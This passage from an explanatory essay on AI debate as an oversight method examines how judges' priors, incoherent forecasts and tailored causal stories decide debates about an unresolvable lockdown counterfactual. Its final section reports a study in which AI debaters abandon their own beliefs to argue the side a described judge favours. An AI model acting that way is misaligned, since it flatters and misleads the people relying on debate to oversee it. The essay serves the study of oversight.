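| At least 30% | £1 | £1 | 20p |
| At least 20% but less than 30% | Nothing | £1 | £1.20 |
| Less than 20% | Nothing | Nothing | 20p |

Nobody could ever settle these bets, but Bob's point doesn't depend on settling them, because he gains in every row.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit someone could guarantee per £1 of total stakes. For Alice this is 10p, which Bob gets by making each ticket worth 50p. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this number is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that moves furthest. Alice could move both of hers to 60%, a change of ten percentage points each.

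She can also resolve the inconsistency in other ways. If she raises the 50% to 75%, she still thinks a cut of at least 30% is likely, but if she lowers the 70% to 45%, she thinks it slightly unlikely. Bob has proved that at least one of her numbers is wrong, but not which one, and her answer to the main question depends on which she changes.

Alice's error is an error on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts of counterfactuals, but some checks depend on which account the judge accepts. Suppose Bob gives a 40% chance to "deaths would have fallen by at least 30%" and 40% to "deaths would have fallen by less than 30%". On Stalnaker's account he has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%. They may not have to on Lewis's, which allows both claims to be false.

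### Consistency tests for AI forecasters

When researchers can't yet know the right answers, they have used the same kind of check on AI systems. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in chess evaluations, forecasts and legal judgments. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

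*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such contradictions predict accuracy. The researchers scored forecasters on ten checks and compared the results with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). On questions from prediction markets, inconsistency on a check of conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error. For the rule that Alice broke, the correlation was 0.51 on those questions and 0.21 on a second set drawn from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on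 the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

Newer models still contradict themselves, but how often depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar had 15 models forecast the next day's return on a stock, with separate questions about 14 overlapping events. Someone betting against the contradictory forecasts could have guaranteed a profit, which ranged from about 0.2p to 20p per £1 staked. For one model, even adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased this profit. When they asked that model all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same pattern. Across separate conversations, models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini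 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios. If the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) saw related outcomes together, this may help explain why it reported excellent consistency for most of them.

These results support cross-examining isolated copies of a debater, since a debater that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones match. But they suggest that honest debaters will contradict themselves fairly often, so a judge shouldn't treat every contradiction between copies as evidence of a lie.

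Consistency predicts accuracy to some extent. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, so a correlation across different models doesn't help a judge decide between them.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' contradictory answers are worse than their other answers. Potash asked each model for the probability of an event, then asked how likely each possible hidden cause was and how likely the event was given each cause, from which the same probability can be calculated. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave direct answers within two percentage points of the calculated ones on average. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth.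 The worse answer was usually the direct one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but usually the calculated one for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Potash also asked the models what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, and their answers nearly always agreed with their own calculations. But his prompts gave them a complete table of the relevant factors. Alice and Bob disagree about something that isn't in any such table of England's record.

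Removing contradictions from forecasts can improve their accuracy only slightly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) adjusted the probabilities from a GPT-5.1-based forecaster to the nearest consistent set. This removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise the forecasts together, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain was 2.7%. Most of the extra accuracy therefore seems to come from the evidence and arguments in the reasoning rather than from consistency itself.

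Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts reduced its contradictions, although it wasn't trained for consistency. This method needs outcomes, which unresolvable counterfactuals never have. Andrews and Sarkar can measure coherence without outcomes, but they point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

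### Refuting Alice does not prove Bob right

Suppose Alice had argued from the model in which people take two weeks to obey. Bob shows that contacts fell on 23 March, which contradicts her model. But the order model fits the record perfectly, and it also implies that deaths would have halved. Bob has refuted Alice's reason for answering "yes", and "yes" may still be the right answer. Because the question has only two answers, proving "yes" false would establish "no", but finding an error in Alice's argument proves much less.

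Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. Under that assumption, catching Alice in a lie shows that Bob is honest. They knew the assumption might be false, but they wanted to make honesty the best strategy in training, and how the judge rules when both debaters lie doesn't affect that. It matters a great deal, though, to anyone using the verdict as evidence about England, because both debaters could be wrong. For example, deaths might have fallen by 25%, which neither model predicts.

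Catching errors is most informative when the wrong side can't avoid making them. Anyone who argues that the melting ice cube raises the water level has to contradict physics somewhere, and a good opponent can look for the contradiction. But Alice and Bob can each defend their model without saying anything false about the record, so if one of them makes an error, the judge mainly learns who was less careful.

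Perhaps neither debater makes a mistake. Alice gives a 90% chance that deaths would have fallen by at least 30% and a 95% chance of a fall of at least 20%. Bob gives 10% and 15%. Both pairs of probabilities are coherent, both models fit the record, and every copy repeats the same story under cross-examination. Unless the rules let a debater win by showing that the question can't be settled, the judge has to choose between them based on how plausible each model seemed beforehand.

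## How the judge's prior decides between stories that fit the record

When Alice and Bob have finished and neither has made a mistake, the judge still has to name a winner. Bayes' rule determines how much a judge who reasons perfectly should have changed their mind during the debate, and if both models fit the record equally well, they should not have changed it at all.

### Weighing evidence in log-odds

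Write M₁ for the order model, M₂ for the visible-deaths model and E for the evidence. The judge's odds are the probability of M₁ divided by the probability of M₂, and Bayes' rule updates them like this:

P(M₁ | E) / P(M₂ | E) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [P(E | M₁) / P(E | M₂)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is under the order model than under the visible-deaths model. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

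new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

Suppose one judge gives the order model a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.3, so their odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 7. If Alice could produce evidence 100 times as probable under the order model, the odds would become 700 to 3 and 300 to 7, or probabilities of 99.6% and 97.7%. The evidence would add the same amount to both judges' log-odds, so the gap between their log-odds would stay the same. The judges would still nearly agree, because close to certainty that gap is only a small difference in probability.

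Observationally equivalent models assign the record the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judges' probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. More data of the same kind would not change them.

A debate can still change a model's probability by ruling out other models. Suppose the judge starts with 0.35 on the order model, 0.15 on the visible-deaths model and 0.50 on the model in which people take two weeks to obey. Bob shows that contacts fell on 23 March, which rules out the two-week model. The probabilities of the other two models double to 0.70 and 0.30, but the odds between them stay at 7 to 3.

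### Two judges who hear the same debate

The order model implies 50% fewer deaths and the visible-deaths model implies 10% fewer. A judge who gives the order model probability p therefore expects deaths to fall by 50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p per cent.

| Judge's prior for the order model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in deaths | 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38% | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% |
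| Probability that the cut is at least 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Verdict on "at least 30%" | Yes | No |

The judges have heard the same arguments, accepted the same facts and made no errors, and they give opposite verdicts.

The 38% and 22% figures are averages over the outcomes each judge considers possible. No model on offer implies either figure, so neither judge thinks deaths would have fallen by exactly that much. In this example, asking whether the expected cut exceeds 30% gives the same verdict as asking whether a cut of at least 30% is more likely than not, but only because both answers happen to change at p = 0.5. If the question had been about a cut of at least 20%, the judge with a prior of 0.3 would expect a 22% cut but consider a cut of at least 20% only 30% likely. The rules of a debate should specify which of the two tests the judge uses.

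Giving every model the same weight is still a choice of prior, because the result depends on how the judge counts the models. With two models, equal weights give an expected cut of exactly 30%, which leaves the judge undecided. Suppose Bob points out that his model comes in two versions. In one, people react to deaths on the news, and in the other, to deaths among people they know. Both imply a 10% cut. Equal weights on the three models lower the expected cut to about 23%, and the verdict becomes "no", though nothing about England has changed.

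If the judge's 0.7 reflects years of studying how people respond to public orders, "yes" is a sensible verdict even though it follows the prior. But a judge who already knew the record and what each model implies could have given the same answer before the debate began.

### What data update and what they leave alone

Econometricians have a more general version of this result, which also covers quantities that can take a range of values. Poirier (1998) notes in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that a Bayesian can always analyse a model whose quantities are not all identified, as long as the prior is a proper probability distribution over all of them. But the data are uninformative about some of these quantities, and the Bayesian's beliefs about those do not change.

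Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, restate Poirier's result in a form that shows where the prior survives. Write φ for a quantity that the data identify, θ for one that they don't, and y for the data. Whatever y is, the rules of probability give

P(θ | y) = ∫ P(θ | φ, y) P(φ | y) dφ.

The probability of the data depends on φ but not on θ. Once φ is known, then, y carries no further information about θ, and P(θ | φ, y) is just P(θ | φ). This leaves

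P(θ | y) = ∫ P(θ | φ) P(φ | y) dφ.

The data change the second factor, the judge's beliefs about φ. The first factor, what the judge believes about θ for each value of φ, comes from the prior, and no amount of data changes it.

If the judge's beliefs about θ and φ are independent, P(θ | φ) is the same for every φ, so learning about φ doesn't change what the judge believes about θ. If the beliefs are linked, learning about φ can "spill over" onto θ, as Koop and colleagues put it. In an invented example, φ is how quickly infections were doubling, which the record reveals, and θ is whether most people would have obeyed an order on 16 March. Two judges both think that doubling every three days and every five days are equally likely. One thinks that a fast epidemic frightens people into obeying, and the other thinks that it makes them fatalistic.

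| | Fear judge | Fatalism judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of obedience if infections double every 3 days | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of obedience if infections double every 5 days | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of obedience before the debate | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probability after both learn that it was 3 days | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both judges would have answered "yes" before the debate. Afterwards one still says "yes" and the other says "no", although they agree on every fact that came up. The debate moved them a long way but contained no evidence about obedience. They learned only the doubling time, and each judge's prior determined how that affected the judge's answer.

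Koop and colleagues warn economists about this mistake in DSGE models, which are large models of a whole economy in which people's expectations affect what they do now. Economists who fit these models often check whether the data were informative by comparing their beliefs before and after seeing the data. Koop and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead, because beliefs about an unidentified quantity can change too. They suggest simulating larger and larger data sets and checking how fast the estimate becomes more precise. Its precision grows in proportion to the amount of data if the quantity is identified, and more slowly if it isn't. A judge with a simulator could use the same check to find out whether more evidence of a given kind would ever settle a dispute.

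In one of their examples, two economists reach a stalemate much like the one between Alice and Bob. One believes in a simple model where expectations matter, and the other believes that the economy moves at random around its normal level. Both accounts imply the same pattern in the data, so neither economist can use the data to persuade the other.

Data about identified quantities can sometimes logically restrict an unidentified one. *On the Predictive Distributions of Outcome Gains* is about people who decide for themselves whether to join a programme. We never observe the same person's outcome both with and without the programme, so the correlation between the two outcomes is unidentified. But we can learn from the data how each outcome correlates with the unobserved traits that lead people to join, and the three correlations have to be consistent. If both outcomes correlate at 0.8 with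 those traits, for example, the correlation between the outcomes can't be lower than 0.28. The data therefore rule out part of the range, much as the two recovery rates did in the medical trial, and the judge spreads belief over the rest according to the prior.

### Feature debate

So far the debaters have had no choice of answer. Predicting what they would say if they could choose requires a model of the debate as a game. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built one in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* to find out which questions reward true answers. They mention a choice between two immigration policies as a question on which a compelling lie might win.

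Their simplest version is called feature debate. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some quantity f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. The digit game, in which agents reveal pixels, was the inspiration. The rules are:

1. Chance picks a world from a known probability distribution, and both debaters see all of it.
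2. The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
3. Chance decides who starts. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N of them. They can't usefully lie, because the judge could check a feature and punish the lie.
4. The judge, whose prior is the distribution in step 1, works out f̂, the average value of f given the features revealed.
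5. The debater who answered a₁ receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the other loses the same amount.

If Alice answers 0.7, Bob answers 0.3 and the judge ends up at 0.6, Alice receives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is Bob's distance from the judge's final belief minus her own. The truth affects this payoff only through the features that the debaters reveal. The judge is also a little naive, since they ignore the fact that a debater selected each feature.

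Whoever gave the higher answer wants to raise f̂, and the opponent wants to lower it. Let L be the judge's final belief under perfect play when the debater who wants to raise it goes first, and U the final belief when that debater goes second. Having the last word never hurts, so L is at most U. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the ones between L and U. Averaged over who starts, Alice's payoff is

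(distance of Bob's answer from the range L to U) − (distance of Alice's answer from it).

Whatever Bob does, Alice can't gain by answering outside the range, and all answers inside it are equally good for her.

Whether this produces the truth depends on how many features the debaters can reveal. If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so L and U both equal the true value and honesty is optimal. If f depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail completely. Suppose f is 1 if an odd number of the first N + 1 features are 1s and 0 otherwise, and each of those features is a fair coin toss. Until the judge has seen all of them, f is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's belief stays at ½. Either debater can keep it there by revealing irrelevant features. The only optimal answer is therefore ½, the judge's starting belief, even though the true value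 is always 0 or 1.

In other cases the range is very wide, and almost any answer is optimal. Suppose the question is again whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but it covers many features, all of them 1s, and the judge believes that 1s are rare. Each time a debater reveals another 1, the judge assumes it was the last and switches from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, so the debater who speaks last wins.

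### When no feature bears on the counterfactual

More rounds would fix the odd-or-even debate but not the lockdown debate. To model the lockdown, let f be the fraction of deaths that an order on 16 March would have prevented. It is 0.5 if most people would have obeyed and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the debaters may reveal any feature of the world except the one that records whether most people would have obeyed, and the judge considers that feature independent of all the others.

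This restriction is an application of Kovařík and Carey's model, not a theorem in their paper, but their proof still applies because it uses only the payoffs and the random choice of who starts. f̂ stays at its initial value whatever the debaters reveal, so L and U both equal the judge's prior mean, and that mean is the only optimal answer for either debater. Alice and Bob should both answer 38% before the judge with a prior of 0.7 and 22% before the other judge.

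They should do so even if they know the true answer. Debaters in this model see the whole world, including the feature that they can't reveal. Suppose that people would have obeyed, so the true cut is 50%. If Alice says 50% and Bob says 38% to the judge who expects 38%, Alice loses despite telling the truth, with a score of |0.38 − 0.38| − |0.38 − 0.50| = −0.12. She would score −0.28 if she told the truth to the judge who expects 22% and Bob said 22%.

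If the only permitted answers are "yes", counted as 1, and "no", counted as 0, then f̂ is the judge's probability of "yes". With a prior of 0.7, a debater who says "yes" when the opponent says "no" receives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so both debaters should say "yes". With a prior of 0.3, both should say "no". If the rules assign the debaters opposite sides, the judge's prior determines the winner before the debate starts.

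Kovařík and Carey also analyse debates in which the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, and their formula brings the log-odds back. If both debaters play well, the judge's final log-odds are

prior log-odds + (the N strongest pieces of evidence for "yes") − (the N strongest pieces for "no"),

where the strength of a piece of evidence is the size of its log-likelihood ratio. Take away all the evidence that bears on the question and only the prior log-odds remain.

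The restricted debate would also pass a test that Kovařík and Carey propose for catching bad debates, even though it is uninformative. They advise checking how much the debaters' payoffs change when the speaking order is reversed, because a large change means that the debate is probably far from rewarding the truth. In the restricted debate, the payoffs don't change. Yet the judge with a prior of 0.7 ends up 12 percentage points from the truth if people would have obeyed, and 28 points from it if they wouldn't have.

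In feature debate the judge's prior is correct by construction, because chance picks the world from that same distribution. An answer of 38% would then be right on average over many worlds, even if it were wrong in each one. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a judge whose prior differs from the true distribution, but they leave that to others. They say that failures which are rare in their model might become normal with such a judge. For the lockdown, it isn't clear what the true distribution would be. Spring 2020 happened only once, so nobody can check a judge's 0.7 against how often people obeyed over many repetitions, and neither judge can show that the other is the biased one.

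The model leaves out much of real debate. Kovařík and Carey consider it critical to debate's success that debaters can make broad claims and be held to them, but their debaters can't do this. Adding such commitments would let Bob catch Alice contradicting herself, but it wouldn't reveal the missing feature. The independence assumption matters more. If the judge thought some checkable fact was more likely in a world where people would have obeyed early, revealing that fact would move f̂ and give the debaters something to argue about.

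### Do priors wash out?

A standard Bayesian reply to worries about priors is that they matter less as evidence accumulates. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic initially expects heads on about 11% of tosses and an optimist on about 89%. After 600 simulated tosses, of which 64.3% were heads, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 64% and 65% respectively.

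David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. An optimist and a sceptic watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the sceptic gives zero probability to every event that the optimist does, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, as QuantEcon explains, the sceptic can be certain that their forecasts of the entire future will become arbitrarily close. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the optimist can be certain of this too. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) write in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that the two must "agree on what events are possible".

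The condition can fail. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time and another is certain that it is 70%, each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, and no number of tosses will make them agree. The two lockdown judges meet the condition because they consider the same two models possible and differ only in the weights they give them.

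The two judges satisfy the condition perfectly but still disagree about the counterfactual. Let x be the probability that both models give to some possible record. The judge with a prior of 0.7 gives that record a probability of 0.7x + 0.3x = x, and the judge with a prior of 0.3 gives it 0.3x + 0.7x = x. As long as orders and visible deaths keep occurring together, the judges make identical forecasts of everything they will ever observe, and they did so even before the first case. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem guarantees agreement only about future observations, which don't include how many people would have died under an earlier order.

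Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) base *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* on this distinction. Two people can agree about how often each kind of signal will appear and still disagree about the hidden state behind the signals. Acemoglu and his coauthors point out that someone evaluating a policy wants to know what it would do if a government adopted it, not what other researchers will estimate for similar policies.

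They also show that agreement can fail when the evidence does bear on the question. In their simplest example, the hidden state is A or B, and people observe a long series of signals, each "a" or "b". If everyone knows that signals match the state, for example, 75% of the time, the long-run share of "a" signals reveals the state and everyone eventually agrees. Agreement can fail when people have a little doubt about what the signals mean. Carol is almost certain that signals match the state 75% of the time and Dan is almost certain that it is 76%, each to within a quarter of a percentage point. Both leave a tiny probability that the signals are worthless. Before any signals arrive, Carol gives state A a probability of 1/3 and Dan gives it 2/3.

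| Long-run share of "a" signals | Carol's probability of A | Dan's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 76% | 1/3 | Almost 1 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the share settles at 75%, Carol concludes that the state is A. Dan expected 76%, and after enough signals he can tell the difference, so he decides that the signals are worthless and goes back to his prior. If the share settles at 76%, Dan concludes that the state is A and Carol goes back to her prior. Whatever share they observe, their probabilities stay at least about a third apart. At the start, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

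Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people do reason like Dan, even though his reaction may seem perverse. More of the same evidence can make people doubt what it means. For example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it at every site they test, they will begin to suspect their instruments.

The example uses specially chosen beliefs, but such beliefs always exist. However firmly two people's assumptions guarantee agreement, an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about the signals can leave both almost certain of lasting disagreement. Whether doubt has this effect depends, in one family of cases, on how quickly a person's probabilities fall away from the share of matching signals they expect. Suppose Carol expects 80%, Dan expects 60%, both start at even odds between A and B, and the observed share of "a" signals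 is 80%. If Dan's probabilities fall off as fast as a normal curve and his doubt is small enough, he too becomes almost certain of A. If they fall off only with the square of the distance, his probability of A levels off at 80%, however small his doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people with very little doubt can agree closely for a long time before their beliefs separate.

Differences between priors can therefore disappear, and often do, when the evidence bears on the question and people broadly agree about what it means. In the lockdown debate, the evidence doesn't bear on the question that divides the judges. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a closer parallel from game theory. Players who repeat a game forever may never try certain moves, so they never learn what would have followed and can disagree about it indefinitely. Similarly, if a country never orders a lockdown until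 deaths are visible, both judges could predict wave after wave of an epidemic equally well, and neither would learn whether people would have obeyed an earlier order.

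## How debaters choose causal stories to suit the judge

So far Alice has always defended the order model and Bob the visible-deaths model. Real debaters can choose which causal model to offer, and they do so after seeing the record and perhaps learning something about the judge. Even if they never misstate a fact, they can influence the verdict by how they interpret the facts.

### A story made to fit the record

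Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built a theory of this kind of persuasion. A persuader and a receiver (here, a debater and a judge) see the same data. The persuader then proposes a model, which specifies how probable those data would be in each possible state of the world. The receiver has a prior over the states but none over the models, because they wouldn't have thought of the persuader's model on their own. They compare it with the model they already had by working out how well each fits:

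fit = sum over all states of P(data | state) × P(state).

They adopt whichever model fits better, and then update by Bayes' rule as if it were true.

The main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. Before seeing the record, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the entrepreneur's success rate has never changed. A persuader who wants the investor's money claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter.

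| | True story: one success rate throughout | Tailored story: a new rate after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this exact record | 1/60 = 1.7% | 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3% |
| Forecast for the sixth startup | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |

The true story has a single success rate for all the startups, and no single rate makes that mixture of failures and successes very likely. The tailored story has a low rate for the failures and a high one for the successes. The record is five times as probable under the tailored story as under the true one, so the investor adopts the tailored story and gives the sixth startup an 80% chance of success.

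The investor has overlooked that the persuader chose where to put the change after seeing which startups had failed. Suppose the investor had listed the possible stories beforehand, giving a probability of 1/2 to no change and 1/8 to a change after each of the first four startups. Averaging over all five stories, the investor would have forecast about 70%, which is still too high but closer to 57%. This method protects a judge only against stories they think of in advance, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that persuaders are better at inventing stories than receivers are.

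Debaters could instead commit to their interpretations before seeing the data. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who must do this and finds that persuasion is still possible. The persuader can supply several interpretations and let the receiver pick one once the data arrive. It is too late to try this for England's first lockdown, because everybody already knows what happened.

### What a rival persuader changes

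A persuader can't make the receiver believe just anything. By Bayes' rule,

P(state | data) = P(data | state) × P(state) / P(data) ≤ P(state) / P(data),

since P(data | state) can't be more than 1. P(data) is the story's fit, so a story that doubles the probability of some state can make the data at most 50% probable. The more a story changes the receiver's mind, the worse it fits.

This gives an advantage to whichever debater the judge already agrees with. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.3 to "most people would have obeyed an order on 16 March". Alice points out that contacts fell as soon as the government gave the order, which she says is typical of a country where people do as they are told. To bring the judge to 0.5, she needs a story with a fit of at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Bob can answer that contacts were certain to fall on 23 March whether or not people would have obeyed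 earlier. His story has a fit of 100%, so the judge adopts it and stays at 0.3. If the judge had started at 0.7, Alice could have used the same argument against Bob.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. If one persuader wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, another wants it as low as possible, and the receiver will consider any story, the only equilibrium is for the receiver to keep their prior. In the startup example, competition between the persuaders leaves the investor forecasting 50%, as if there were no record, even though the record supports a forecast of 57%. In the restricted feature debate, by contrast, the judge's prior mean was the best answer because no available evidence bore on the question.

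An honest persuader who insists on the true story also does badly. If the investor will consider any story, someone promoting the startup can still push the investor's forecast as high as 99%. But one false story fits the record 29 times better than the truth and would leave the investor with exactly the right beliefs. An opponent who tells that story can hold the forecast to 76%. Under this theory, even well-meaning debaters therefore have an incentive to overstate how well they can explain the past.

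These results assume a receiver who doesn't discount a story because the teller is biased. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold, at least in direction, if receivers are more sceptical or average over the stories they hear. When receivers will consider only some stories, competition moves their beliefs towards their prior, but not all the way. Facts with only one plausible reading also limit what a persuader can do. In a debate about England, the daily death counts may be such facts, but people's reasons for staying at home can plausibly be read in more than one way.

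### Receivers who want hope, and receivers who want proof

People may also adopt the causal story that would give them the best outcome if it were true, as the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler proposed in 2020. *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) illustrates this theory with masks. Suppose masks reduce the spread of a disease. If most people believe this, they wear masks and there are few cases. A rival story, that masks do nothing, then looks attractive, because if it were true, people could stop wearing masks and cases would stay just as low. If most people believe the rival story, they stop wearing masks and cases rise. The true story then looks more attractive, because it implies that people could reduce cases by accepting the small nuisance of masks. Each story becomes more appealing as the other becomes more popular, so neither can fully replace the other,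 even though one is true.

A judge of this sort would probably favour the order model, because it implies that a government can halve deaths next time by acting a week sooner. The visible-deaths model implies a much smaller benefit from acting sooner.

In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) consider receivers who care only about the data. The persuader can't falsify anything but chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a causal diagram connecting them. The receiver sees exactly how the revealed variables are correlated. A naive receiver accepts any diagram consistent with those correlations. A sophisticated receiver accepts the claim that x affects y only if x affects y in every diagram consistent with the correlations.

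Showing that x and y are correlated is enough to convince a naive receiver that x affects y. A sophisticated receiver would point out that y might affect x instead. If y does affect x, no choice of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that x affects y.

In simplified England, a naive judge would accept either the order model or the visible-deaths model, since both fit. A sophisticated judge would accept neither, and so would struggle to pick a winner if the debate's rules required one.

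Sophisticated receivers can still be wrong. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's example, people with an MBA earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead both to MBAs and to high pay. A business school reveals one more variable, how long people have been in their jobs. Experience raises pay and is unrelated to having an MBA, but among people on the same pay the two are correlated. The employee reasons as follows:

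1. If high pay led people to take MBAs, experience would too, because it raises pay. Experience and MBAs would then be correlated across the whole workforce, and they aren't.
2. If an MBA and experience both raise pay, they should be unrelated overall but correlated among people on the same pay, which matches the data.
3. No other diagram of the three variables fits, so an MBA must raise pay.

The employee has been careful about reverse causation but hasn't allowed for causes that nobody mentioned. To correct the mistake, an employer has to reveal both ability and social skills. If the employer reveals only ability, MBAs and pay are still correlated among equally able people, so the employee keeps believing in the causal link. If there were more common causes, the employer would have to reveal all of them. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that it is often much easier to establish a causal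 link than to rule one out. In a debate with a limit on statements, the side arguing that a policy made no difference may therefore have the harder job, even when it is right.

The two theories differ on whether speaking first is an advantage. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that a receiver who has adopted a story keeps it until new data contradict it, which favours the first speaker. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the receiver only compares how well the stories fit the data, so a later speaker can win with a story that fits slightly better.

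### How well people reject a false story

In a 2025 laboratory experiment at the University of Zurich, Ambuehl and Thysen asked 414 people to decide how much to invest, with real money at stake. In each round, two advisers disagreed about how four variables affected one another: the investment, the payoff and two coloured counters. Each adviser recommended an investment and said how much each of the two recommendations would pay.

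Participants could check the advisers' claims against 18 charts of correlations. Suppose an adviser said that investment affected the payoff only through the yellow counter. Then investment and payoff should be uncorrelated whenever the yellow counter stayed the same, and one of the charts showed whether they were. Nobody explained this to the participants, who had to work out which charts mattered.

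In the 14 main rounds, one adviser was right and the other was wrong. The average participant followed the right one in 10 rounds, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. From the pattern of choices, Ambuehl and Thysen estimated what kinds of people they had:

- About three fifths could reject every kind of model that contradicted the data, although they still chose at random in roughly one round in five.
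- Another 24.1% detected only some kinds of contradiction. Many of them understood simple correlations but not correlations with a third variable held fixed.
- The remaining 17.5% made no consistent use of the data.

Tripling the stakes didn't improve these results. Knowledge of statistics predicted who did well, but political views didn't. In four further rounds, both advisers were wrong. In three of those, one adviser contradicted the data less often than the other, and about 60% to 70% of participants chose that adviser.

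These results are encouraging for debate, since the participants had no opponent pointing out the contradictions. They give little support to the theory that people choose the most hopeful story. Only 3.8% of participants did so in the main rounds, while 18.3% tried to limit their losses in case they were wrong. When Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the charts and the models, about a third chose the adviser who promised the best outcome. But that share fell below a tenth when the screen showed what each choice would pay if the other adviser was right, so most of the hopeful choices seem to have come from misunderstanding.

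The experiment has an important gap for unresolvable counterfactuals, because at least one chart could always distinguish the two advisers' models. Ambuehl and Thysen deliberately left out pairs of models that imply the same correlations, and suggest studying them in future research. They also showed the true correlations instead of estimates from small samples, so nobody could win the way the startup persuader did, by overfitting.

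Participants who couldn't tell which adviser was right often chose the one whose advice would do less damage if it was wrong. These cautious choices may be the best clue to how judges decide when the data can't settle a question. If judges treat counterfactuals the same way, a judge who dreads needless deaths more than needless lockdowns might side with Alice without believing that she is more likely to be right. The verdict would then depend on the judge's values as well as their prior.

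### AI debaters who know their judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models choose their side to suit the judge. The questions were subjective, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The judge can't look up the answer to such questions, as with unresolvable counterfactuals.

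The researchers first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

For each of these questions, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. If a model put duty ahead of revenge, for example, its judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. They did this for debates and for consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. For comparison, they also asked the model to choose a side without describing the judge.

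The models rarely abandoned their own beliefs when they knew nothing about the judge, but they often switched to the judge's side when a description of a sentence or two suggested that the judge disagreed with them. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The researchers hadn't trained any of the models to win debates. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching: Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

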